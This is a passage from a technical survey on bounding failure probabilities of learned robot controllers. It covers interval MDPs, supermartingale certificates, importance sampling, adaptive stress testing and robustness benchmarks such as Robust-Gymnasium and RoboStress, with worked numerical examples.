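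The horizon hardly grew, and the 20 steps apply to the easiest task, which has two state variables and simple motion. The tests also did not include motor faults, although Bacci and Parker write that their model could easily be extended to cover them.

### When the fault rate is uncertain

MOSAIC assumes that the engineer knows the fault rate exactly, but a rate estimated from tests has a margin of error. Suppose the ledge robot's motor doubles a step with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. The result depends on whether this rate stays the same throughout the run.

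First take a fixed but unknown rate p, with the bold agent starting at cell 2. The robot falls on its first step with probability p. Otherwise it moves to cell 1 and, as before, can fall only on the third step, by taking a single step up to cell 2 and then a double step down. The failure probability within three steps is therefore

p + (1 − p) · (1 − p) · p

This is 0.181 for p = 0.1 and 0.447 for p = 0.3, and it rises steadily in between.

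Now let the rate change from step to step, with values p₁, p₂ and p₃. The formula becomes

p₁ + (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂) · p₃

It is highest when p₁ and p₃ are 0.3 but p₂ is only 0.1, because a double step up from cell 1 takes the robot to cell 3, where it is out of danger for the next step. This gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.489. The lowest value comes from the opposite choice and is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.163. The same calculations can be continued for longer runs:

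| Doubling rate between 0.1 and 0.3 | Failure within 3 steps | Failure within 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed but unknown | 0.181 to 0.447 | 0.404 to 0.790 |
| May change at every step | 0.163 to 0.489 | 0.373 to 0.826 |

An ordinary interval MDP calculation gives the wider ranges because it uses the worst probabilities separately at each step. The narrower ranges require solving the chain for each possible p. On the ledge, checking the smallest and largest p is enough, but in general the worst value of p may lie between them.

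A fixed rate usually describes a single motor over a short run better. Wear changes little within minutes, and the rate is uncertain because nobody has measured this motor for long enough. If the engineer knows how the rates vary among motors, they can also average the results, as with a lasting sensor error. If half of all motors have a rate of 0.1 and half have a rate of 0.3, the robot falls within three steps with probability 0.314.

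But the rate may also depend on what the motor is doing. The worst case in the wider range has a rate of 0.3 for steps down and 0.1 for steps up. A gearbox that slips more easily in one direction would behave this way on every run. Unless tests have ruled out such effects of load, direction or temperature, the engineer should use the upper limit of 0.489, which also covers every fixed rate and is at worst somewhat pessimistic.

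### Recent attempts to go further

An interval MDP gives each possible next region a separate probability interval, which discards information about the combined probability of several regions. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives an example in which a random push falls into one of five equally likely ranges. Pushes in one of these ranges always move the machine into one of two particular regions, so the two regions must have a combined probability of at least 0.2. The interval MDP has a lower limit of zero for each region, so it allows both to have zero probability.

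Their alternative fixes the probability of each range of pushes and takes the worst case only over the regions that this range can reach. They prove that its bounds are never looser than those of an interval MDP with the same regions. MOSAIC's model already has this form, with faults in place of pushes. The new model can also be up to ten times faster to solve, but this advantage disappears as the number of state variables grows or the ranges of pushes become finer. The method designs a controller rather than checking a trained one, so using it on a neural network would still require finding out which action the network takes in each region.

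*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) builds interval MDPs from recorded runs, which helps when the machine's equations are unknown, but the bounds then hold only with a certain statistical confidence. Its other construction uses a limit on how quickly the machine's behaviour can change between neighbouring states. This can make the result more pessimistic by adding transitions that never occur in the recorded runs.

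Agents with memory remain especially difficult to verify. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that earlier methods for converting recurrent networks into finite models grow exponentially with memory size and work only for small networks. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call scalability the main bottleneck for any proof about many steps. They also note that there are no standard benchmarks for such proofs, which makes progress hard to measure.

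A short horizon would matter less if engineers could join short proofs end to end. An hour of cartpole contains about 25,700 seven-step periods, so keeping the failure probability for the hour below 1 per cent would require a bound of about 0.0000004 for each period. The proof would also have to show that the pole ends each period within the original range of starting states, since otherwise the next proof does not apply. MOSAIC calculates only the probability of reaching an unsafe state, so it counts a pole that is still upright after seven steps as a success, even if the pole is already tilting too far to save.

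## Certificates that bound the chance of failure over unlimited time

A *supermartingale certificate* bounds the chance of failure over any length of time with a single proof. It gives every state a number V that measures how precarious that state is. If V never rises on average from one step to the next, the chance of ever failing is at most V's starting value.

### Three conditions and what follows from them

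Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, give the basic rule. A function V of the state is a certificate if

- V(s) ≥ 0 for every state s
- V(s) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state s
- E[V(s′) | s] ≤ V(s) for every safe state s

Here s′ is the next state of the closed loop, so the expected value averages over all the randomness in the policy, the motors and the surroundings. A supermartingale is a random sequence that never rises on average.

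The guarantee follows from *Ville's inequality*, which Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, also use. If M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on form a supermartingale that starts at 1 and is never negative, then for any δ between 0 and 1

P(M_n ≥ 1/δ for some n) ≤ δ

Let M_n be the value of V at step n divided by its value at the starting state s₀, and freeze V as soon as the machine enters an unsafe state. When the machine fails, V is at least 1, so M is at least 1/V(s₀). Setting δ = V(s₀) gives

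P(the machine ever fails) ≤ V(s₀)

The reasoning is close to that of Markov's inequality. Suppose a share F of all runs fails within k steps. V is at least 1 in those runs and at least 0 in the others, so its average over all runs is at least F. But the average never rises above V(s₀), so F cannot exceed V(s₀). This bound does not depend on k, so it holds for every horizon.

Clark's false theorem also relied on a condition about average change, but its conclusion was safety with probability one. The result here is weaker, since a machine that starts at V = 0.01 may still fail in one run out of a hundred.

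The true failure probability meets all three conditions, and no certificate can be smaller. An engineer who cannot calculate it can look for any function that passes the one-step test and use that function as an upper bound. Unlike MOSAIC's calculation, testing a certificate requires looking only one step ahead. For this reason, *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) describes certificates as "locally checkable" proofs.

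### A robot that slips

A robot stands x steps from a drop, on ground that extends without limit in the other direction. The agent always tells it to step away. It does so with probability 0.8, but with probability 0.2 it slips one step towards the drop. Take V(x) = 4^(−x), which is 1 at the drop and never negative. Anywhere else, its expected next value is

0.8 · 4^(−x−1) + 0.2 · 4^(−x+1) = 4^(−x) · (0.2 + 0.8) = 4^(−x)

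V stays the same on average, so it is a certificate. From three steps away, the chance of ever falling is at most 4^(−3) = 1/64, or 1.6 per cent.

The bound is exact here. If the robot slips with probability p below 0.5, its chance of ever falling is (p/(1 − p))^x. Abate and colleagues use the same kind of walk with a slip probability of 0.49. A walk that starts ten steps from zero still reaches it with probability 0.67, because it drifts away very slowly.

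### Why the robot may never fall

As the section on guarantees explained, noise of constant strength eventually drives a machine out of any bounded region. The slipping robot's region is unbounded, so it can keep moving away from the drop. It does so by an average of 0.6 steps per move, and its remaining risk of falling shrinks as it gets further away.

Suppose there is now a wall ten steps from the drop, so that a robot at x = 10 that tries to step away stays where it is. The expected next value there is 1.6 times the current value, so the condition fails. It fails only at this position, but the robot is now certain to fall eventually. Starting three steps from the drop, it lasts 2.3 million steps on average, or 27 days at one step a second.

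A certificate can still cover a limited time. If V rises by at most c per step on average, the argument above gives

P(failure within k steps) ≤ V(s₀) + c · k

With the wall, c is 0.6 · 4^(−10), or about 0.00000057. For 36,000 steps the bound is 0.016 + 0.021 ≈ 0.036, and the true figure is about 0.03.

Much of the work on neural certificates is instead about tasks that end. A *reach-avoid* guarantee gives the probability that the machine reaches a goal without entering an unsafe state first. It requires V to fall by at least some fixed amount ε per step on average until the machine reaches the goal. Since V cannot drop below zero, the machine cannot wander forever. The guarantee does not cover what happens after the machine reaches the goal.

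### When the slip rate is wrong

The proof that V(x) = 4^(−x) is a certificate uses the slip rate of 0.2. If the rate is really 0.3, V rises by 37.5 per cent per step on average and the proof fails. The table shows the true chance of ever falling at various slip rates:

| True slip rate | From 3 steps away | From 10 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (as certified) | 0.016 | 0.00000095 |
| 0.21 | 0.019 | 0.0000018 |
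| 0.3 | 0.079 | 0.00021 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.017 |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 1 |

At a slip rate of 0.3, the chance of falling from three steps away is (3/7)³, about five times the certified figure. From ten steps away, it is about 220 times as high as certified. An error of one percentage point in the slip rate nearly doubles the chance of falling from ten steps away, and measuring the rate that precisely takes about 6,000 observed steps. Smaller certified probabilities depend more on the exact disturbance model.

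When the condition fails, the engineer loses the proof of safety, but the robot is not necessarily dangerous. At a slip rate of 0.3, a robot that starts three steps away still has a 92 per cent chance of never falling. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore test the condition while the machine runs, which a later section covers.

The engineer can also choose a certificate with some slack. V(x) = 2^(−x) falls by 20 per cent per step on average at a slip rate of 0.2, and it meets the condition for every rate up to one third. From three steps away, its bound on the chance of failure is 1/8, which is eight times the exact value for a rate of 0.2 but remains valid at 0.3, where the true chance is 0.079. The bound also holds if the rate changes from step to step but never exceeds one third, because the condition is still met at each step.

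### How a neural network learns to be a certificate

Guessing a formula works for a robot on a line, but rarely for a machine under the control of a neural network. Researchers therefore train a second network to represent V. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes the general pattern, in which a program trains the network on samples and then uses full knowledge of the model to check it everywhere. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, do this as follows:

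1. **Train a policy.** An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm produces the agent. For the two-dimensional test systems, this takes less than 30 seconds.
2. **Propose a certificate.** The learner trains a network V with three hidden layers of 128 units. The training error measures how far V violates the conditions at a sample of states.
3. **Check it.** The verifier divides the state space into cells and tests a stricter version of the conditions at the centre of each, so that a pass covers the whole cell.
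4. **Refine or retrain.** If a cell fails only because it is too large, the verifier splits it. If the centre itself violates the original conditions, V is not a certificate, and the verifier returns the violations it has found to the learner as counterexamples.

The learner may also adjust the policy in each round, which makes a proof easier to find. The finished proof then applies to the adjusted policy, not the original from ordinary training, so an engineer who has already tested the original has to test the adjusted one.

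The stricter test in step 3 relies on *Lipschitz constants*, which limit how steep a function can be. If two states differ by at most τ, the policy's actions differ by at most L_π · τ, where L_π is the policy's constant. The next states then differ by at most L_f · (L_π + 1) · τ, where L_f is the constant of the machine's dynamics, and the values of V at those states differ by at most τ · K, with

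K = L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1)

The verifier therefore requires the expected next value of V from the cell's centre to be more than τ · K below the lowest value of V in the cell. To calculate this expected value, it also divides the possible disturbances into cells and assumes the highest value of V in each.

### Why checking is the expensive part

If V falls by 0.01 per step on average and K is 20, the cells can be at most about 0.0005 wide. A square with sides of length 3 contains 36 million such cells, and a cube with the same sides contains 216 billion. Splitting only the cells that fail the test saves much of this work.

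This method only partly avoids the explosion in the number of states, which Abate suggests certificates may avoid because they do not require a finite model of the machine. It removes the growth with the horizon that limited MOSAIC to seven steps, but dividing the state space into cells brings back the growth with dimension. Another approach is to give the conditions to a general solver for logical formulas, but according to Badings and colleagues, such solvers do not scale to large networks.

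K also tends to be large. Calculating the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is intractable, so verifiers use upper bounds, which can be far too high. A demanding safety target makes K even larger. For a required success probability ρ, Badings and colleagues scale V to be at most 1 in starting states and at least 1/(1 − ρ) in unsafe states. With ρ = 0.999999, V must rise from at most 1 to at least a million, so if a starting state and an unsafe state are one unit apart, L_V is at least 999,999.

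### What logarithms add

Badings and colleagues train the network to represent the logarithm of V instead, which only has to rise from 0 at the start to ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, at the danger. In the slipping robot example, 4^(−x) grows by a factor of about a million between ten steps away and the drop, mostly in the last few steps, while its logarithm rises steadily by 1.39 per step.

If U is the logarithm of V, the reach-avoid condition becomes

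ln E[exp(U(s′))] ≤ U(s) − ε

The verifier can test this without converting U back into the steep function V. In one worked example from the paper, the cells can be more than 60 times as wide in each dimension, so a system with two state variables needs at least 3,600 times fewer cells.

They combined this with tighter estimates of the Lipschitz constants and tested targets of up to 0.999999. The table gives the highest probability proved for each system and the average running time, without the initial training of the policy:

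| System | State variables | Proved probability of reaching the goal safely | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 0.999999 | 42 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | 0.999999 | 175 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.999999 | 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 0.999999 | 137 s |
| Triple integrator (a larger linear system) | 3 | 0.999999 | 454 s |
| Planar robot | 3 | 0.9999 | 400 s |

Without either improvement, the same program reached a probability of 0.999 on the first system and 0.8 on the pendulum and collision avoidance. It found no certificate for the harder layout within the 30-minute limit. With both improvements, raising the target probability added little time. The first linear system took 47 seconds for 0.8 and 42 seconds for 0.999999.

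The method is still difficult to scale to systems with more state variables. In preliminary tests on a system with four, it proved a probability of 0.9999 within 90 minutes, but in only five of ten attempts. It also needed different settings for different systems when the starting policies came from other training algorithms.

These results hold over unlimited time, while the bounds for MOSAIC's pendulum cover only seven steps, though the problems differ. MOSAIC checked a fixed policy under motor faults, whereas Badings and colleagues could adjust the policy and added noise with a known triangular distribution. The proofs do not cover Gaussian noise because they rely on the noise having a maximum size. As with the robot ten steps from the drop, a proved failure probability of one in a million is guaranteed only if the real noise matches the assumed noise.

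### Building the check into training

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) combines the learner and the verifier. For every cell, its program calculates the worst possible violation of each condition, and the training error is the sum of these violations. Once the error reaches zero, the network is a certificate and needs no further check. The program splits the cells with the largest violations and merges others to limit the total number. It can also train the policy at the same time as the certificate.

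This method, which applies to continuous time with Brownian noise, produced proofs for systems with up to five state variables. According to Kong and colleagues, earlier examples in that setting had only two. One of the earlier methods, *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024), certifies a given policy, such as a neural controller that balances a pendulum. Like Clark's theorems, such proofs assume that the policy responds at every instant.

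For ten state variables, Kong and colleagues train on randomly sampled states instead of dividing the state space into cells. This establishes, with high confidence, that the conditions hold in all but a small part of that space, which is much weaker than a bound on the failure probability. In the earlier example, the wall breaks the condition at one position out of ten and raises the chance of ever falling from 1/64 to 1. A small exception may be harmless if the machine rarely goes there or V barely rises, but we cannot tell from the confidence figure whether either is true.

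### Value functions as certificates

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already estimate a *value function*, which gives the expected discounted reward from each state. Using this function as a certificate would save much work. If the reward is 1 for falling and 0 otherwise, the value of a state without discounting is its failure probability, which is the best possible certificate. But with a discount factor γ below 1, the expected next value is V/γ, slightly higher than the current value V, so the certificate condition fails in every safe state from which a fall is possible.

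Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) find rewards for which the value function does provide a certificate, in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*. In the simplest case, the agent must keep returning to a goal and earns 1 for each step it spends there. The certificate is the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), minus the value function. As the agent approaches the goal, its wait for a reward gets shorter, so the value rises on average and the certificate falls. The proof requires the expected time to reach the goal to stay below a fixed limit.

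They tested the certificates on a slippery 20 by 20 grid, where a move went in the intended direction two times out of three and sideways otherwise. For each of eight tasks, they compared a policy that succeeds with probability one with a policy that does not. The certificates were valid for all eight successful policies and for none of the others, and the model checker PRISM confirmed this classification.

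The method covers only tasks that the agent completes with probability one. One rejected policy succeeded with probability 0.83, and the method gives no bound for such a policy. The researchers solved for the value functions exactly, which is possible on a small grid, and left tests in continuous spaces to future work. A neural network's learned value function would be only approximate, so a verifier would still have to check it, which is the step that takes the most computation.

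### Certificates for an unknown rate

If the engineer does not know the slip rate p, the certificate can depend on it. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, add each unknown number to the state as an entry that never changes, much as an earlier section did for a broken motor. For the slipping robot, V(x, p) = (p/(1 − p))^x is a certificate for every fixed p below 0.5 and gives the exact chance of falling for each. Unlike 2^(−x), it does not cover a slip rate that changes during the run, because the entry for p stays constant.

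Their program searches for V among polynomials of limited degree. The test system was a random walk along a line whose drift, noise strength or both were unknown. The program had to divide the possible values of these unknowns into those for which some controller reaches a target with probability at least 0.9, and those for which every controller misses it with probability at least 0.1. In two of three versions, it classified 87.5 per cent of the range within three minutes. In the third, it ran out of time after 15 minutes. The walk has only one state variable and the program works with polynomial controllers, so the method is still far from handling a trained neural network.

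One of the safety certificates printed in the paper does not meet the required condition. V rises by 0.011 for each unit the state increases. With the largest permitted action, 0.6, and a drift of −0.125, the average change in V per step is 0.011 × (0.6 − 0.125 − 0.25), which is positive. A reader can find this error with one line of arithmetic because the condition involves only a single step.

### Noisy sensors, broken motors and larger machines

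These methods mostly assume that the policy reads the true state. In the setting of Henzinger and colleagues, for example, the controller receives the exact state, and nature draws each disturbance independently from a known distribution. The three conditions themselves allow sensor noise. For fresh errors and a policy without memory, the verifier can use the averaged policy π̄ from the section on sensor noise:

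Σ π̄(a | s) · E[V(s′) | s, a] ≤ V(s)

V is still a function of the true state, but nobody has to observe that state while the machine runs. Lasting errors and policies with memory are harder to handle because they add variables to the state. Current methods can handle only about five variables, fewer than half of what a freely moving drone needs even without faults.

Permanent faults also limit how low a certificate can bound the chance of failure over unlimited time. A motor that breaks with the same small probability at every step is certain to break eventually. If the machine then crashes at least half the time, whatever state it is in when the motor breaks, no valid certificate can put the chance of ever failing below one half. The bound can be small only if the agent usually survives the fault or the task ends before the motor is likely to break.

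## Estimating failure rates by simulation and fault injection

The proofs in the last two sections need a mathematical model of the machine and work only for small systems. An engineer with only a simulator can still run the agent many times with random disturbances and count the failures. This method works for any policy, including one with memory, and its accuracy does not depend on the number of state variables. However, a good agent fails so rarely that the count may stay at zero.

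### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent fails with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would have a chance of only 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So np is about 3, and

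upper limit ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. A hundred clean runs show that the failure rate is below 3 per cent, and showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million clean runs. For the hovering Crazyflie, three million ten-second flights would take 347 days without a break. In simulation they would contain three billion time steps, 500 times as many as the agent's training. (The 17 per cent given earlier for 20 clean hardware trials is slightly above 3/20 because it is the upper end of a two-sided interval.)

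A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the engineer needs 4.7 million runs instead of three million. Extending the test only after a failure also weakens the guarantee a little. An agent whose true failure rate is one in a million runs would pass this two-stage test 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

An agent must be far better than the target to pass reliably. If its true failure rate is one in three million, a third of the maximum allowed, it has only a 37 per cent chance of completing three million runs without a failure. For a 95 per cent chance, its failure rate must be about one in 58 million.

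Measuring a failure rate takes more runs than showing that it is low. After k failures, the typical relative error of the estimate is 1/√k, so reducing it to 10 per cent requires about 100 failures. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives a failure rate of about 0.00036, or one failure in roughly 2,800 runs, for a policy that controls the four-legged Go2. Observing 100 failures at that rate would take about 280,000 runs, and 50 trials on a physical robot would have a 1.8 per cent chance of producing even one failure.

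All these figures describe the simulator. If its gusts are weaker than real ones, more runs only measure the wrong rate more precisely.

### Making faults common

Fault injection saves most of this effort. The engineer causes a fault on purpose and counts how often the run fails, as in the bit-flip studies described earlier. Suppose a motor breaks in one flight in 10,000, and the drone crashes in 100 of 1,000 flights with an injected motor fault. Motor failures contribute 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001 to the probability that a flight ends in a crash, provided that the injected faults occur at the same moments of a flight as real ones.

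*Importance sampling* extends this idea to any combination of random disturbances. The engineer draws them from a new distribution q that makes dangerous disturbances common, then corrects for the change by giving each run a weight. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) gives the standard formula:

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of the disturbances x under the real disturbance model. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs divided by the total number of runs.

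For example, take a machine that executes two commands per run and fails only if it loses both. It loses each command independently with probability 0.001, so its true failure rate is one in a million. The engineer simulates it with a loss probability of 0.5:

| Commands lost | Real probability | Probability in the simulation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.000001 | 0.25 | 0.000004 |
| Only the first | 0.000999 | 0.25 | 0.004 |
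| Only the second | 0.000999 | 0.25 | 0.004 |
| Neither | 0.998001 | 0.25 | 3.992 |

A quarter of the simulated runs fail, and each failed run has a weight of 0.000004, so the weighted failure rate is 0.25 × 0.000004 = 0.000001, which matches the true rate. After 300 runs, the typical error of the estimate is 10 per cent. Plain counting would need 100 million runs for the same precision.

The engineer can also reuse the 300 runs for a different disturbance model. Suppose losses come in bursts, so that a second loss follows a first with probability 0.1. The real probability of losing both commands is then 0.0001 and the weight becomes 0.0004, so the same runs give a failure rate of one in 10,000. The assumption about bursts changes the estimate by a factor of a hundred, far more than the 10 per cent sampling error.

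### When importance sampling misleads

Long runs can make an importance-sampling estimate far too low. Suppose a machine executes 1,000 commands and fails if it loses any two in a row, and its true failure probability is about 0.001. If the simulation raises the loss probability to 0.5 for every command, a typical run loses 500 commands and has a weight of about 10^(−1199). The estimate is then practically zero, even though practically every run fails. Stopping each run at its first failure helps, but an estimate from 300 such runs would typically still be about a hundred times too low, because the simulated machine hardly ever survives long enough to show the later failures.

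When the new distribution gives too little probability to some of the failures that matter in reality, a few runs have enormous weights, and the estimate depends on whether the sample includes one of them. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates how often language models produce rare outputs, calls this problem *under-coverage*.

For the machine with 1,000 commands, a better choice is to raise the loss probability to 0.5 only for the command right after a lost one and leave it at 0.001 otherwise. About 39 per cent of runs then fail, mostly with weights of 0.002 or 0.004. But this choice requires knowing in advance how the machine fails.

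Suppose the machine with two commands has a second weakness that nobody knows about. Its sensor freezes in one run out of 100,000, and the machine then always fails, so the true failure rate is 0.000011. The engineer makes lost commands common but leaves the freeze rate unchanged, so 300 runs have a 99.7 per cent chance of containing no freeze. The estimate is then 0.000001 with a typical error of 10 per cent, although the true rate is eleven times higher. If a freeze does occur in a run without lost commands, that run's weight of almost 4 raises the estimate to about 0.013, over a thousand times too high.

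A common check is to average the weights of all runs, failed or not, since the average should be close to 1. This exposes the problem with the long runs, where the average is almost zero, but misses the frozen sensor, where the weights average about 1 whether or not anyone has considered that fault.

Some methods learn the new distribution automatically. The *cross-entropy method* starts with events less severe than a failure and gradually adjusts the distribution towards real failures. According to *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), the estimates become less stable when there are several separate ways to fail. The Go2 study mixes two distributions so that every scenario keeps some chance of appearing. If an engineer draws one run in ten from the unchanged disturbance model, no weight can exceed 10, which prevents the very large weights that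 under-coverage can cause. Mixing hardly helps with the frozen sensor, which would still appear in only one run in 100,000. If a freeze did occur in a run without lost commands, its weight would still be about 3, and an estimate from 300 runs would be almost a thousand times too high.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

A search can look for weaknesses that nobody has thought of. In *adaptive stress testing*, a second learning program chooses the disturbances and tries to make the agent fail. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the task as

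maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t) subject to s_t being a failure

where a₀ to a_t are the disturbances, not the agent's actions. At each step the program picks a disturbance, such as an error in a sensor reading, and the simulator moves on and returns the probability of that disturbance. The program's reward is typically the logarithm of this probability, with a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Logarithms add up where probabilities multiply, so the highest total reward belongs to the most probable failure.

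With Gaussian noise, an error of z standard deviations lowers a run's log-likelihood by z²/2. If the agent fails once its errors add up to four standard deviations, a single large error lowers the log-likelihood by 8, while four errors of one standard deviation each lower it by 2 in total. The four small errors are about 400 times more likely, so the search tends to find runs with many small errors in the same direction.

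In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee (2018) applied the method to a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system and searched for the most likely near misses. The method needs no access to the simulator's internals. However, in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that the search tends to produce failures that no controller could have avoided, and to find the same types repeatedly. Adding knowledge about driving to the search gave them a wider range of failures.

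### Searching for the smallest deviation

In *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) searched for the smallest change to a machine that makes its controller break a safety requirement. They expressed each requirement as a formula whose value is the remaining safety margin. For a car that must stay between two lines, a negative value means the car has crossed one.

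The search has two layers. The upper layer changes the machine, for instance by making a car steer more weakly than the simulated car used in training. The lower layer runs up to 100 simulations of the changed machine to find the run with the lowest margin. The upper layer uses this margin to choose the next change, and tries 100 changes in all. Both layers use an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best candidates and varies them at random.

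The table shows the smallest change each method found that causes a violation. The distances are normalised, and zero means an unchanged machine. The last column shows results with an added rule that favours changes whose worst run looks different from the unchanged machine's worst run.

| System | What varies | One-layer search | Two layers | Two layers, extra rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | masses, pole length, push force | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
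| Lunar lander | wind, turbulence, gravity | none found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Car, Circle | force, speed and steering response | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| Car, Run | speed and steering response | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Cruise control | mass, acceleration of the car ahead | not possible | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | inflow and outflow | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

The two-layer search did better than an existing one-layer tool with the same number of simulations, although the difference was negligible for the water tank. The extra rule helped in four of the six systems. The two car controllers came from the 2022 study of safe agents under observation errors and had been trained for robustness, but small changes in the cars' response were still enough to make them unsafe.

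*RL Robustness Analysis*, a summary on one researcher's website, describes the work as covering steering, friction and sensor noise. The paper does not vary friction or sensor noise in any of its six systems, so its results give no evidence about either.

### A failure found is not a failure rate

For the car in the Run task, the two-layer search with the extra rule tried 300 changes over three searches and found 109 that caused violations. Because the search targets failures, this 36 per cent rate mostly measures how well it finds them, not how often the car fails. Zhang and colleagues also count a change as a violation if it produces a single bad run, however improbable, and leave a version with probabilities to future work.

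They prioritize small changes because these are more likely to occur, but which changes are likely depends on the machine. For example, a delivery robot's mass may change by 20 per cent with every load, while its steering never drifts by more than 2 per cent.

The failure rate can be much higher than the probability of the most likely failure. For the machine with 1,000 commands, the most likely way to fail is to lose the first two, which has a probability of one in a million. The failure rate is about a thousand times higher because the two losses can occur at about a thousand different places in the run.

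If a search finds no failures, the agent may be safe, or the search may have missed them. The rule of three does not apply, because the runs are not independent samples from the disturbance model. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that such searches usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures. A search is still a good first step for an engineer who wants to estimate a failure rate. If stress testing had revealed the frozen sensor, the engineer could have made freezes common in the next round of importance sampling, and the estimate would have included them.

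### What Robust-Gymnasium tests

The Robust-Gymnasium benchmark of Gu and colleagues provides a common set of disturbances and more than sixty tasks from eleven collections, including walking robots, robot arms and groups of cooperating agents. Users can disturb the observation, the reward, the action or the environment. Disturbances can be random or adversarial, and the environment can also change in other ways, such as a longer robot torso or an extra arm that gets in the way. Users also choose whether the disturbance occurs at every step, at intervals or once per episode, and whether it is present in training or only in later tests.

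The random disturbances are Gaussian or uniform by default. Gu and colleagues used them to test several kinds of algorithm:

| Algorithm | Task | Disturbance | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (standard) | HalfCheetah | Gaussian noise of 0.1 or 0.15 in observations or actions | Fell quickly, especially if noise was absent in training |
| OMPO (robust) | Ant | Gravity between 9.8 and 19.6 m/s², varying wind | Fell significantly |
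| CRPO (constrained) | Walker2d | Gaussian noise of 0.15 or 0.3 in actions or reported costs | Fell quickly |
| PCRPO (constrained) | Walker2d | The same | Better than without noise |
| CRPO and PCRPO | Walker2d | Gaussian noise of 0.3 in observations | Both earned less reward |

The noise figures are standard deviations. The paper reports scores only as curves, which show the direction of each effect but don't allow exact comparisons. PCRPO's improvement under noise is surprising, but it comes from only three training runs per setting and disappeared when the noise affected the observations.

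Another test used a language model as the adversary. The model received the state of a simulated ant and returned a falsified one, with errors limited to between 0.2 and 0.8. This reduced the reward more than uniform random errors from the same range. But those random errors are always positive, equivalent to a constant bias of 0.5 plus a random part of up to 0.3 in either direction, so the test provides little evidence about ordinary noise, which is centred on zero.

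None of these results is a failure probability. The HalfCheetah earns reward for running fast, so a lower score may only mean that it ran more slowly. The newer benchmark *RobustRLlib* (2026) comes closer to measuring safety by recording how well a simulated humanoid survives under delays.

### What Gaussian and uniform noise leave out

By default, this noise has the same strength in every state and is independent from one step to the next. Real sensor errors often persist, as an earlier section explained, and errors in a robot's joints depend on what the robot is doing and has just done. Worn gears, for example, have play between their teeth. When the motor reverses, it turns a little before the joint follows, so the error depends on the direction of the last movement. A heavy load pulls an arm down at every step, so the errors do not cancel out.

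Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors*, tested policies on RoboStress, their benchmark for a simulated robot arm, which combines friction, gear play, flexible joints and errors in compensating for gravity into seven scenarios. The policies are large networks that act on camera images and written instructions, and they learned from demonstrations instead of by trial and error. One of them, π0.5, completed 97.0 per cent of its tasks without added errors but averaged 49.1 per cent across the scenarios. Training it with Gaussian noise on its commands raised this average to only 51.0 per cent.

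They also compared the simulation with a real arm carrying a bowl that held one kilogram of weights. The real arm deviated more from its intended path after it grasped the bowl. RoboStress reproduced this increase and matched the real deviations better than Gaussian noise did. The comparison was biased towards RoboStress, because the researchers had fitted it to that arm but had taken the size of the Gaussian noise from another study. However, freshly drawn Gaussian noise of any size would not start pulling the arm down when it picks something up.

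The effect of an error also depends on where it enters the loop. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine policies of the same kind in 881,500 simulated episodes, changing one property of the robot's hardware or set-up at a time. Across the eight policies with complete results, success fell from 93.2 per cent to 76.7 per cent at medium severity and 50.9 per cent at the highest. Noise in the arm position reported to the policy had almost no effect, probably because the policies could see the arm in the camera images. When the researchers put the same noise into the position used by the arm's low-level controller, one policy's success fell from 96 to 47 per cent at a noise level of two centimetres, a weakness that testing only the policy's input would have missed.

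These benchmarks still use modelled faults. *SEAR* (2026), which uses LIBERO-RIG, explicitly makes no claim that its severity levels represent drift measured in real robots. *Failing Gracefully* lists many kinds of gradual and sudden faults, but its fault injector so far supports only a few, including shut-down joints, noisy sensors and drifting readings. The injector also records the contacts and forces that follow a fault, which a success rate does not measure.

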